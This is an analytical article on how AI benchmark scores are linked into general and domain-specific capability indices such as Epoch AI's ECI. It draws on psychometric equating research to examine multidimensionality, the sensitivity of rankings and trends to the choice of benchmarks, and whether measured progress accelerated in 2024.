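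A set of benchmarks fails this condition if a fixed share of the benchmarks depends on a second ability. Suppose a quarter of the benchmarks test agentic skill and the rest test only knowledge. About one pair in sixteen then consists of two agentic benchmarks, and among models with equal knowledge, scores on the two benchmarks in such a pair still rise and fall together. Adding more benchmarks in the same proportions leaves that share at about one in sixteen, so the average does not approach zero.

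The LSAT also seems to violate the assumption that a test measures a single ability. In *LSAT Dimensionality Analysis*, Douglas, Kim and colleagues (1999) found what appear to be two dominant dimensions in three of its forms. The links between LSAT forms work anyway, probably because the forms blend the two abilities in similar proportions, which is all that Dorans and colleagues require for linking two tests.

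So essential unidimensionality isn't necessary for a good link. It may not be sufficient either, because a bridge is only a small part of a test, and an ability that is minor in the whole test can be major in the bridge.

### Lower correlations and unequal groups

Admissions tests can't show what happens when two abilities are almost unrelated, so researchers have simulated it. *Evaluating the effects of multidimensionality on IRT true-score equating* (Bolt, 1999) compared IRT with two older methods. One matches the average and spread of scores on two forms, and the other matches percentile ranks. Ricker reports that in one of Bolt's simulations, the correlation between the abilities ranged from 0.3 to 1, and one form was easier than the other on the second ability only.

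IRT did at least as well as the older methods at correlations of 0.7 or more, and perhaps slightly worse than matching percentile ranks at 0.5 or less. All three methods give each person a single score and could share the same bias, so these results are weaker evidence that IRT links tolerate several abilities than they are often taken to be.

In a 2009 dissertation at Rutgers University, Staniewska simulated a problem closer to that of an AI index. Her example is a general science test whose mix of physics, biology and chemistry changes from one form to the next. The errors grew as the abilities became less correlated, and grew more as the forms became less similar. For the population as a whole, the errors stayed small. But for people of very high or very low ability, or when groups had different ability distributions, the one-ability link worked well only if the forms were very similar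 and the abilities highly correlated.

Most of what people want from an AI index falls under that exception, because frontier models are by definition at one extreme and two generations of models are groups with different distributions.

Ricker ran her own simulation of such cases. Each form had 68 questions based on the LSAT, including 16 shared questions used to link the forms. She placed questions that measured a second ability among the shared questions, among the others, or in both parts. She then linked a form to itself, using results from two groups of simulated students. A perfect link would leave every score unchanged, so any change is error. The table shows the average change in points when the second group was 0.3 standard deviations stronger on both abilities.

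| Correlation of the abilities | Second ability in both parts | Only in the other questions | Only in the shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.33 |

The largest error is only 2% of the maximum score, but it still affects most students. An error of more than half a point can change a score after rounding, and the share of students with such an error rose from 15% in the top left cell to 84% in the bottom right cell. When the two groups were equally able, no average error exceeded 0.49 points.

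The second group was ahead by the same amount on both abilities, which causes no bias under the earlier formula. But that formula assumes the slopes are known, and here the fit had to estimate them. Suppose the scale mainly follows the first ability, and a question depends only on the second, which correlates with the first at $\rho$. Within one group, the expected result on that question rises only $\rho$ times as fast along the scale as along the second ability. The fit therefore estimates a gain of 0.3 as $0.3/\rho$, which is a full standard deviation at $\rho = 0.3$. This probably explains much of the last column. An index that fits all generations of models together should have less of this problem, because its slopes also reflect the progress between generations.

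Ricker also linked pairs of forms with different questions, and the average error was between 3.2 and 3.9 points in every condition, even with a single ability. She concludes that IRT equating isn't robust when forms differ this much in difficulty. But the link probably didn't cause most of this error, because each form had 52 questions of its own, and luck on those questions alone would make a student's two scores differ by about three points even with a perfect link.

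A difference of 0.3 standard deviations between groups is already large for exams. Ricker cites Kolen and Brennan's warning that differences of this size cause errors with any equating method. The same difference would be tiny for AI models. If models from the same month have a standard deviation of 5 points, as assumed earlier, a year's progress of 13 points is 2.6 standard deviations.

Many of these simulations also assume that strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another. *Effect of noncompensatory multidimensionality on separate and concurrent estimation* (2001) drops that assumption and finds that the size of the bias depends on how the abilities combine. The usual simulations may therefore be a poor guide for agentic tasks, where one missing skill can make the whole attempt fail.

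### What the bridge should contain

Testers generally want the shared questions to be a miniature version of the whole exam. Ricker's table supports this, since errors were smallest when the second ability appeared in both parts of the test. She found the same pattern in two real teacher licensing tests. However, her three layouts also differ in how many questions measure the second ability. She also cites Klein and Jarjoura (1985), who found a similar advantage for well-designed sets of shared questions when the groups differed, using older equating methods.

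The question format can matter as well. Li, Chen and Li (2018), in *Exploring the Accuracy of MIRT Scale Linking Procedures for Mixed-format Tests*, simulated a mathematics test with 40 multiple-choice questions and 12 written-answer questions. The two formats measured separate abilities. The bridge contained only multiple-choice questions in one set of links and both formats in the other. The correct link would multiply abilities by 1 and add 0.

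| Correlation of the two abilities | Multiple-choice bridge | Mixed bridge |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | × 1.00, − 0.01 | × 1.01, + 0.01 |
| 0.8 | × 0.99, + 0.00 | × 1.00, + 0.01 |
| 0.5 | × 0.95, + 0.05 | × 1.00, + 0.01 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the multiple-choice bridge would place a student who is two standard deviations below average 0.15 standard deviations too high. This error is modest, but Li and colleagues drew the students from a distribution with the same average on both abilities. Their simulation therefore leaves out the main danger for AI, that one ability grows faster than the other.

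In the simulations in Cao's *Mixed-Format Test Equating* (2008), the mix of subject areas in the bridge hardly affected the results. The mix of formats began to matter when the formats measured more distinct abilities, especially if the groups differed. Both mattered less than how closely the bridge matched the statistical properties of the whole test. The simulated abilities correlated at 0.75 or more, so these findings may not extend to skills as different as recalling facts and operating a computer.

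Still, Cao's finding about formats fits what Desai and colleagues saw in AI benchmarks, where the scoring method was a better predictor than the subject of which benchmarks agreed. A bridge between two groups of models should probably match the target in how the tests are run and graded, as well as in subject.

Test-takers may also behave differently on the bridge. The SAT used to try out future questions in an extra, unscored section, and links based on that section had unexpected errors. Stocking and Eignor (1986), as described by Ricker, suspected that students tried less hard there. They simulated students with a lower ability on the section's 24 questions and got errors in the same direction. Something similar could happen in AI if a developer runs a new benchmark with a carefully tuned set-up and an old one with default settings.

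### The same link in every subgroup

Exam testers have a check that needs no theory of the abilities involved. If two tests measure the same thing, the conversion between their scores should come out the same whether one estimates it from men or women, or from strong or weak students. Dorans and Holland (2000) called this population invariance and proposed a measure of how badly a link violates it:

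$$\text{RMSD}(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\sqrt{\sum_g w_g\,[e_g(x) - e(x)]^2}$$

Here $e(x)$ converts a score of $x$ on one test to the scale of the other, using everyone's data, and $e_g(x)$ does so using only data from subgroup $g$. The weight $w_g$ is the subgroup's share of the population, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of scores on the second test. A value of 0 means all subgroups give the same link.

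LSAT score conversions appear to differ little between ethnic groups. *Assessing the Effect of Multidimensionality on IRT True-Score Equating* (1995), by André De Champlain, examined Black, Hispanic and white test-takers. A model with two abilities adequately described the answers of the Black and white groups, while the Hispanic group needed a more complex model. The score conversions for the Black and Hispanic groups nevertheless appeared equivalent to those for the white group and for everyone together. According to Ricker, De Champlain's 1996 article also found only small differences, mostly among low scores.

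When links in real data vary between groups, a plausible cause is that the tests measure several abilities. Skaggs and Lissitz (1988), in *Effect of examinee ability on test equating invariance*, simulated groups of low, medium and high ability and found that three equating methods gave reasonably similar links for all of them. They inferred that multidimensionality probably explains the variation in real data. Because they reached this conclusion by elimination, it depends on the simulation having covered the other plausible causes.

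The five bridge models between GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME allow a rough version of the check for AI. The average gap in difficulty is 34.6 points for the two versions of GPT-4 and 24.3 for the three smaller models from 2024. If these are treated as two subgroups, their root mean square deviation from the pooled gap is about 5 points, before dividing by $\sigma$. Rounding could account for a good part of that, but a testing program would need to investigate an exam with such a discrepancy before reporting its scores.

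### Scales that span school grades

Some school tests place pupils from different grades on one scale so that teachers can follow their growth. This process is called vertical scaling, and Kolen distinguishes it from equating. Vertical scaling is the closest human parallel to a scale that spans generations of AI models, because the tests intentionally differ in difficulty and the groups differ in ability.

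Vertical scaling usually assumes that the tests for all grades measure the same ability at different levels of difficulty. Strachan, Cho and colleagues (2021) describe two ways this assumption can fail. The ability a test measures may change from one grade to another, which they call construct shift, and almost all pupils eventually master the low-level skills. Arithmetic may separate pupils well in third grade but hardly at all in eighth, where algebra separates them instead. AI benchmarks have similarly moved from school word problems towards research mathematics and long agentic tasks.

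In *Examining the effects of multidimensionality on vertical equating*, Doody found that links were worst when one test measured a single ability and the other measured several. Links were about as good when both tests measured several abilities as when both measured one. If older AI benchmarks mostly test knowledge and newer ones mix knowledge with agentic skill, AI scales fall under the first, worse case.

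The bias matters most for measures of growth. Martineau (2006) argued that construct shift can seriously distort estimates of how much teachers and schools add to their pupils' learning, because a gain on the scale reflects different skills in different grades. Comparisons of how fast AI developers improve their models have the same weakness.

Schools have some advantages over AI when linking tests. A curriculum makes most pupils learn the same subjects in roughly the same order, so their abilities tend to grow in similar proportions, while AI developers can change their priorities with each model. Testers can also repair a weak link by giving fifth-graders some fourth-grade questions the following year. In AI, once a developer withdraws a closed model, nobody can run it on a benchmark that would have improved the link.

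## How much do AI scores, rankings and trends depend on the benchmarks chosen?

Dropping benchmarks at random barely changes the pace of progress measured by the Epoch index. Rankings of closely matched models are less stable and can change from one version of the index to the next. The best test for linking bias would remove all the benchmarks in one field, such as agentic work, but there are hardly any published results from such tests.

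### Random subsets

Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model 100 times, each time leaving out a random part of the benchmarks, and measured how fast the best AI models improved. The median pace was 0.54 units a year, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. In ECI points, the median is about 13 a year and the range is 10 to 15. Changing the anchor benchmark or the minimum number of scores per model had little effect, although a lower minimum let in more outliers.

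So no single benchmark drives the trend. But a random subset has, on average, the same mix of content as the full set, so this test mostly measures noise and is a poor check for tilt. Suppose an index has 30 knowledge benchmarks and 10 agentic ones, and each refit uses a random half of them. A typical half has five agentic benchmarks among its 20. An even mix would need all ten, which happens in only about one in 4,600 random halves.

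Suppose that knowledge grows by 1 unit a year and agentic skill by 3, and that the fit weights each ability by its share of the benchmarks. The full set then gives a pace of 1.5 units a year, and about 95% of the random halves give between 1.2 and 1.8. Equal weights would give 2, which is outside that range. Using only the knowledge benchmarks gives 1, and using only the agentic benchmarks gives 3.

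Adding older scores changed the real trend more than taking random subsets did. Ho and colleagues' main result uses data from 2023 onwards. When they added about 100 earlier scores, the pace of progress fell to 0.42 units a year, just below the range from the random subsets. Progress may have been slower before 2023. The drop may also reflect a difference in the tests, since the added scores probably come mostly from older kinds of test. There are too few added scores to separate the two explanations.

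### Benchmarks that developers report

Developers choose which benchmarks to report, and they may train their models with those benchmarks in mind. To see whether this inflates scores, Ho and colleagues estimated capabilities from nine benchmarks that at least one major developer has reported, and separately from ten that no major developer has reported. All the benchmarks date from 2024 or later, which keeps the two sets similar in difficulty. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units (about 3 ECI points) higher on the reported set.

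At 0.55 units a year, 0.12 units is 0.22 years of progress, or about two and a half months. Ho and colleagues call it a sixth of a year, which doesn't match their main trend but would fit the faster pace of 0.69 units a year that they estimate for the period since April 2024.

They also split the benchmarks at random many times to see how often chance alone produces a gap this large. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the anchor benchmark, and averaged 0.22. The gap could therefore be due to chance, and the test gives no good evidence that developers inflate their scores. With only 19 benchmarks, it doesn't rule out an effect of a few points either.

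The content of the benchmarks could also explain the gap. Going by the paper's list of benchmarks and their dates, five of the nine reported ones involve coding, hacking or operating a computer: Aider polyglot, Cybench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal Bench. The unreported ones include games, creative writing and guessing where a photo was taken. If coding specialists did better on the reported set and models that are good with images did worse, the two effects would partly cancel in an average over all models. The same method could test for tilt by sorting the benchmarks by field and measuring each model's gap separately.

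### Close rivals change places

Rankings can change even when the overall trend does not. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists scores from around the end of 2025 that use the same two anchor models as the public index. Ho and colleagues' estimates are only about a month older and can be compared directly once converted to ECI points. Four models were particularly close.

| Model | Ho and colleagues, converted | Epoch AI's later list | Interval in the later list |
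|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 141.4 | 141.0 | 135.7 to 142.8 |
| o1 | 141.2 | 142.3 | 139.9 to 143.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 140.7 | 143.1 | 139.8 to 145.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 139.8 | 141.6 | 138.1 to 143.5 |

OpenAI's o3-mini fell from first of the four to last, but the index as a whole was stable. Across 14 models in both lists, excluding the anchors, the average change was 0.9 points. The overlapping intervals suggest that these four models were too close together for either list to rank them reliably.

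The two Claude models in the table gained about two points each, while OpenAI's o1-mini lost about two. This could be because the later data gave more weight to agentic work. However, older Claude models' scores hardly changed, and the reasoning setting for Claude Opus 4 may differ between the lists, so the pattern could easily be a coincidence.

### Removing a whole field

Three kinds of refit would test for linking bias more directly. The simplest removes every benchmark in one field, such as mathematics or agentic work. Removing the same number of benchmarks at random would show how much of each model's movement is noise. The comparison should use rankings or ratios between score gaps, because fixing the anchors can change the size of a point from one refit to the next.

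Another refit would link two generations of models using benchmarks from only one field. Every other benchmark would be split into two, one for the older models and one for the newer ones, each with its own difficulty. All the scores would still help to rank models within a generation, but only the chosen field would determine the distance between generations. If linking through quizzes gave a very different distance from linking through computer-use tests, the index would have the problem shown in the two-group example.

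The same method works for bridge models. One refit could use only Claude models to connect the agentic benchmarks to the rest, and another could use only OpenAI models. If the agentic benchmarks were estimated to be easier with Claude models as the bridge than with OpenAI models, that would be good evidence that the two developers' models have different capability profiles.

Ho and colleagues published their code, so anyone could run these tests, but there seem to be no published results for the public index. The closest are from Anthropic, which removed families of benchmarks and groups of models from its internal version of the index. The company reports in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that its estimate of acceleration was relatively stable, but it gives no figures for these tests and does not report how results for individual models changed.

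*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) uses the public code to examine the slopes of older and newer benchmarks. Lewis did not refit the index on subsets, because a real change in the trend could disappear just from having less data. This concern is fair, and it is another reason to compare the result of dropping benchmarks with random deletions of the same size.

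In *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab wanted to put people on the same scale as AI models. People have a very unusual profile, since most score close to 100% on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI but close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many AI models do the reverse. A single ability score can't place people above those models on the puzzles and below them on the science questions. For its one-ability version, the lab dropped eight benchmarks that people find easy, and that choice largely determines where people rank relative to AI.

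The lab's scores for AI models also differ from Epoch AI's. It's unclear how much of the difference, if any, comes from dropping the eight benchmarks, because the lab's version also has more benchmarks overall, treats each reasoning setting as a separate model and includes the human results.

### Two versions of one test

METR's time horizons show that revising the set of tasks can change a trend even when the models stay the same. In an audit of progress evidence up to 12 August 2026, Costa linked versions 1.0 and 1.1 using seven models. If one model's horizon is one doubling longer than another's in version 1.0, it is about 1.21 doublings longer in version 1.1 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.39). Leaving out any one model gives a value between 1.13 and 1.28.

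If the horizon doubled every seven months in the old version, it would therefore double about every 5.8 months in the new one (confidence interval 5.0 to 6.9). An analyst who used old results for early models and new results for later ones would see progress speed up by about a fifth, although nothing about the models had changed. This estimate of the speed-up may be slightly too low, because Costa's simple regression treats the old results as free of error.

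In Costa's six-model link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the gaps between models, measured in logits, are almost the same size on both tests, with a ratio of 0.98. But the confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 1.16, so the gaps could still differ by about a fifth between the tests.

More sources would make such links easier to check. In Costa's data, 52 of the 71 quantitative results come from METR's time-horizon programme. None of the 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, has a METR time horizon. The METR results are useful, but they share the same tasks and procedures, so any bias in the tasks affects all of them.

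### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Ho and colleagues fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the best models over time, with the date where the lines meet estimated as part of the fit. That date was April 2024. Scores rose by 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 units a year after it, a ratio of 1.95. This is just short of the ratio of 2 that they had set as the threshold for detecting an acceleration.

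Epoch AI's later analysis, *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, also found a speed-up, from about 8 index points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up too, by 40% in October 2024, compared with 90% for the index.

The method often gives false positives, though. When Ho and colleagues applied it to simulated data with no acceleration, it detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

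That false alarm rate comes from simple simulations in which models have one ability, benchmarks get harder at a steady pace, and each model takes a random quarter of the benchmarks. The rate could be higher if the content of the benchmarks also changed at some point, because a scale whose weight shifts from a slow-growing ability to a fast-growing one will bend upwards even if neither ability speeds up.

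How large would such a shift have to be? Suppose that agentic skill always grows $r$ times as fast as knowledge, and that the scale's weight on agentic skill rises from $w_1$ to $w_2$. If the benchmarks of each period determine the distances within it, the pace changes by a factor of

$$\frac{1 + w_2(r-1)}{1 + w_1(r-1)}$$

The table gives the value of $r$ needed to produce the whole 90% acceleration, starting from a weight of 10% on agentic skill.

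| Later weight on agentic skill | How much faster agentic skill must grow than knowledge |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9.2 times |
| 50% | 3.9 times |
| 75% | 2.6 times |
| 100% | 2.1 times |

A modest change in content therefore cannot explain a near doubling by itself, unless the abilities grew at extremely different rates, but it could easily explain part of it. If agentic skill grew twice as fast as knowledge and its weight in the index rose from 10% to 50%, the index would grow 36% faster even if neither ability had sped up.

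A shift in the scale's weights can also hide an acceleration. Suppose knowledge grows by 16 points a year and agentic skill by 8, and the scale puts 90% of its weight on knowledge and the rest on agentic skill. The index rises by 15.2 points a year. Both growth rates then increase by half, to 24 and 12 points a year, while the weight on knowledge falls to 20%. The index now rises by only 14.4 points a year, so progress appears to have slowed slightly.

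Lewis argues that something like the first case may have happened in 2024, when many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time as models trained to reason. In the fitted index, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without the penalty on large parameter values. We would expect this if newer models improved mainly in reasoning and the newer benchmarks mainly tested it. Scores on those benchmarks would then rise quickly compared with the models' overall level, which would produce steep fitted slopes.

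Lewis acknowledges other explanations for the slopes. The newer benchmarks may really separate models more sharply, in which case the formula handles them correctly. Older benchmarks may look flat because most of the models tested on them score near the ceiling. And if reasoning is a larger part of what matters at higher levels of capability, a scale that shifts towards it may be measuring the right thing.

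The 2024 acceleration in the time horizons may be a similar artifact. According to Lewis, the easiest quarter of METR's tasks are mostly very short software actions, most of the others are longer tasks, and the acceleration appears at about the point where models move from the first kind to the second. Long tasks can magnify small improvements. If a task has ten steps and every step must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate for the whole task from 35% to 60%. If the acceleration in the time horizons is an artifact, it only weakly confirms the acceleration in the index.

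Epoch AI also looked for the acceleration in a subset of mathematics benchmarks and in WeirdML, and Lewis reports that it appeared only in the mathematics benchmarks. That result counts against explaining the acceleration simply by a shift in benchmarks from knowledge to agentic work, although mathematics benchmarks have also moved from school problems towards long chains of reasoning. WeirdML is a cleaner test in one way, because the mix of tasks in a single benchmark doesn't change as the pool of benchmarks does, but one benchmark is also much noisier than an index.

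The trend is least certain in the slow period before the break. In Epoch AI's list, only GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus set new records between GPT-3.5 in March 2022 and April 2024. GPT-4 scores 125.8 (interval 114.6 to 132.7) and GPT-3.5 scores 118.6 (interval 104.3 to 122.2). Epoch AI advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

Some acceleration still seems likely. OpenAI's o1 scored 142 in December 2024, twelve points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored in June, a gain that would take almost a year at the average pace. The evidence for a near doubling is much weaker, because it depends on sparse early data and on assuming that the benchmarks of both periods measure the same thing.

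### Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic calls its version of the index the AECI to avoid confusion with the public one. Only a few results link the two. If those results came mostly from coding benchmarks, for instance, an advantage in coding would look like an advantage on the whole scale.

Comparisons among Anthropic's own models depend less on that link, and Anthropic uses them to look for acceleration. The trend steepened with Claude Mythos Preview, to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier pace, depending on which of three previous models marks the break. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* asks whether this is the start of a faster trend. Anthropic does not know whether the pace will continue, and it attributes the gains it can identify to human research, not to help from AI.

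The range is wide partly because the trend line has few points. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy for Mythos Preview, so its score depends heavily on a few hard ones. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty and says that another reasonable selection could give more or less weight to the model's strengths. Anthropic's error bars come from 100 refits on random samples of 80% of the benchmarks. These samples have the same limitation as Ho and colleagues' random subsets.

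Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and it notes that this is a form of selection. A company probably tracks the skills it is trying to improve. If so, its internal index will tend to rise faster than one built from benchmarks that outsiders chose, even if every score is accurate.

How far ahead a model seems can also depend on the field. In Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, an index built only from cybersecurity benchmarks puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. Neither figure shows how far ahead these models are in general.

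### Does one point always mean the same amount?

Any claim about acceleration also depends on a point representing the same improvement everywhere on the scale, just as a degree Celsius is the same difference in temperature on a cold day and a hot one. Lewis argues that no current measure of AI capability has this property. Benchmark scores, time horizons and the Epoch index can usually show which of two models is better, but not how much better in absolute terms.

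The size of a point on the index depends on the assumed S-shaped curve, which treats a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 73% to 88%. On a straight line, the first gain would be about one and a half times as large as the second. Ho and colleagues tried a straight line with cut-offs at 0% and 100%, and it fitted about as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864. We therefore can't determine from the data which spacing is right.

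Costa's link between MMLU and MMLU-Pro shows how much the choice of score scale can matter. With logits, the gaps between models are about the same on both tests. With plain percentages, the gaps on MMLU-Pro are 1.31 times as large as on MMLU, and with the logarithms of the scores they are 1.98 times as large.

The choice of curve probably makes little difference to the index as a whole. Lewis points out that the scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks, so replacing the scores with ranks would leave the overall picture much the same. He mainly objects to the assumption that every benchmark has a curve of the same shape. There is little reason to expect puzzles, science questions and long coding tasks to all relate to capability in the same way, and without this assumption the data determine only the order of models.

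Time horizons have a natural unit, but using it directly to measure capability leads to odd conclusions. METR estimates time horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, the step between these two versions would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same step is only 1.3 doublings, or about six or seven ECI points by Epoch AI's rule of thumb. The data don't show which description is more accurate.

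Some commenters accept Lewis's argument but doubt that it changes much in practice. One wrote that nearly everyone who works on these metrics already agrees. Another pointed out that temperature once had the same problem, because different kinds of thermometer gave different scales, and that engineers manage by checking whether their measurements predict concrete outcomes. Lewis also recommends asking about specific outcomes, such as security incidents, and thinks economic figures are the least bad summary of overall progress.

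Tilt can reverse the order of two models, but uneven spacing, which only stretches parts of the scale, cannot. Both can distort a trend, though a scale that stretches gradually should bend the trend gradually rather than break it suddenly in a particular month. The current data are too sparse to tell a gradual bend from a sudden break, and Ho and colleagues say that real accelerations may be more continuous than their method assumes.

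## When are separate scales for each capability preferable?

Someone who wants a model for software work has little use for an average that also covers mathematics and geography puzzles. A domain scale uses only benchmarks from one field, so nobody has to decide how to weight that field against others. Epoch AI builds its domain scales on top of its general index. Linking a field's benchmarks from scratch instead takes more data but can also show whether progress in that field is speeding up.

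### Epoch's scales for mathematics and software

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* keeps every benchmark's difficulty and slope as estimated for the general index. It then uses the index's original least-squares method to find the capability that best predicts each model's scores on benchmarks from the chosen field alone. The mathematics and software engineering scales use only benchmarks already in the index.

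Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have slopes of 0.1 and difficulties of 150 and 160. A model with a general score of 155 should get about 62% and 38% on them. If it gets 73% and 50% instead, its mathematics score is 160, which fits both results.

Epoch AI uses the same two numbers to explain its scales. A model with 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well at mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. Its level outside mathematics must be below 155, because the mathematics results also count towards the general score. If they supplied a quarter of the information used for that score, the model's level on everything else would be about 153.

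A domain score can depend on as few as two results, because Epoch AI requires only two benchmarks in the field with scores between 5% and 95%. To get an interval, Epoch repeatedly draws from a model's results at random, with replacement, and refits the model's capability, while also varying the difficulties and slopes. The intervals therefore partly reflect which benchmarks the model was tested on. But if a model has only two results, half of the draws contain the same result twice. If both results imply similar capabilities, the interval can be narrow even if a third benchmark would have implied a different one.

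### Claude's strengths and weaknesses

Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the domain scores of Anthropic's models with their general scores. Most generations of Claude did better on software and worse on mathematics than their general scores would suggest. Recent models still do better on software, but the mathematics gap may be narrowing, since Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general scores and earlier models were further away. The software result is consistent with the errors by developer that Ho and colleagues found when they fitted a single ability to each model, although the two analyses share much of their data.

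A pattern across many models is more convincing than one model's result, because luck on particular questions tends to average out. But a bias shared by the benchmarks would remain. For example, if several software benchmarks happened to use a testing set-up that suits Claude, every generation of Claude would score higher on them.

The gaps between domain and general scores are also relative to other AI models. They should average close to zero across all models, so Claude's advantage in software implies that some other models are at a disadvantage there. Claude's mathematics gap could narrow because Claude got better at mathematics or because competing models improved mainly in other domains.

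A relative weakness is easy to mistake for an absolute one. *How Are Subscores Reported?* describes a lightly fictionalised ten-year-old, Daisy, who was above average in mathematics and exceptionally good at reading. One assessment compared each of her scores with her own overall level, so mathematics looked like a weakness. Her parents took this as evidence of a learning disability and pressed the school into giving her special support. Similarly, a model that scores 163 in mathematics and 165 overall is relatively weak in mathematics, but still better at it than a model that scores 158 on both.

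### Why every field seems to advance at the same pace

Epoch AI warns that its domain scales cannot show which field is advancing faster over the long term. This is because they keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. Suppose a new training method adds 10 points to every new model's mathematical ability and nothing to its other abilities. On a mathematics benchmark that only these models took, they would all do better than their general scores predict. The general fit would therefore underestimate the benchmark's difficulty. The domain scale uses this lower difficulty, so the gain disappears from the mathematics scores as well.

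On benchmarks that span several generations, the slopes have a similar effect. In the example with knowledge $k$ and agentic skill $a$, let agentic skill grow three times as fast, and let the general score $C$ be the average of the two:

| Generation | $k$ | $a$ | General score | Knowledge scale | Agentic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
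| Third | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Here $a = 1.5C$, so the expected logit on an agentic benchmark of difficulty $d$ is

$$a - d = 1.5\left(C - \frac{d}{1.5}\right)$$

The general fit gives the agentic benchmark a slope of 1.5, so the agentic scale divides agentic skill by 1.5. Knowledge benchmarks get a slope of 0.5, so the knowledge scale doubles $k$. Both domain scales therefore rise by 2 per generation.

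Separate scales still show differences between models of the same generation. A third-generation specialist with $k = 2$ and $a = 7.5$ scores 4 on the knowledge scale and 5 on the agentic one. Epoch AI says that the scales can also show a one-off jump, or a family of models that goes from below to above its general level in a particular domain. A jump shared by all new models is harder to see, especially if developers of new benchmarks test them only on models released after the jump.

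### Do the anchors have profiles?

Epoch's documentation gives another reason the domain scales track the general index. After the domain refit, Epoch rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, as on that index. If Epoch does this in every domain, neither model's scores can show it to be stronger in one domain than in another.

The documentation's sentence about rescaling may not describe a separate step for each field. The documentation justifies rescaling on the grounds that the results' scale is arbitrary, but the fixed difficulties and slopes have already set the zero and the unit. Epoch's interpretation of a mathematics score of 160 is also exactly correct only if there is no second rescaling. The sentence may have been carried over from the description of the general index. Readers can check by looking up the two anchors on the domain scales. If their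 scores are not exactly 130 and 150, there was no second rescaling.

If Epoch does reimpose the anchors, other models' profiles change too. Suppose that, before rescaling, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 132 in software and 128 in mathematics, and GPT-5 gets 149 and 151. These invented numbers match the opposite profiles that Burnham's analysis suggests. Rescaling stretches the 17-point software gap to 20 points and shrinks the 23-point mathematics gap to 20. A new model with 160 on both scales would move to about 163 in software and 158 in mathematics. It would then seem good at software and weak at mathematics despite having no speciality, much like the pattern that Epoch reports for Claude.

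This probably can't explain the whole finding, because the false mathematics gap would widen as models improve, whereas Claude's gap seems to have narrowed. Comparing Claude with other developers' models at the same general score would largely remove the problem, because rescaling affects all models at that score in the same way.

### The cybersecurity scale

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch could not just select a subset of the index's benchmarks. It added 34 cyber benchmarks and refitted all the difficulties, slopes and capabilities together, using the older least-squares method. It then held the new difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimated each model's capability from the cyber benchmarks alone.

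The joint scale adds 34 cyber benchmarks to an index of roughly 41, so it leans much more towards cybersecurity than the public scale. Epoch displays the published general scores next to the cyber scores, so a gap between a model's two scores may partly reflect the difference between the two fits. Some models, such as an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, have a cyber score but no general score.

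Splitting a benchmark can also increase its influence. The June 2026 version included one suite of hacking exercises from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) as four benchmarks, one for each difficulty level, which gave the suite more influence than a single average would have had.

Many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were close to saturated, which made the two models look similar. Harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench and ExploitGym, later showed Mythos Preview well ahead. Epoch AI also had to estimate where some benchmarks saturate. ExploitGym's developers think that only 60–70% of its software flaws allow the attack the test asks for, so Epoch counts a raw score of 65% as full marks.

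Adding benchmarks to a scale does not guarantee that it covers the whole field. Most benchmarks in the cyber scale test how well a model can exploit a known flaw. Attackers also need to find flaws, but in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding them in source code. A high cyber score is therefore only weak evidence that a model is good at finding flaws.

### Linking one field from scratch

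A fully separate fit uses only results from within the field. It estimates benchmark difficulties from models tested on several of the field's benchmarks, so progress in other fields has no effect. In the earlier example, a fit to agentic benchmarks alone would give the three generations scores of 0, 3 and 6. If the next generation scored 12, the scale would show a step twice as large as the previous one.

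However, the units of two such scales are not comparable. A separate knowledge scale would give 0, 1 and 2, but its unit is a convention, so it could also give 0, 3 and 6. Setting the same two anchor models to 130 and 150 on both scales would not make the units comparable, because it would define the progress from one anchor to the other as 20 points in each field, regardless of its actual size.

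In *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) analyse 4,272 models on 56 subjects of MMLU and give every subject a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the models. Any two subjects' scales therefore have the same spread, even if models differ enormously in one subject and hardly at all in the other.

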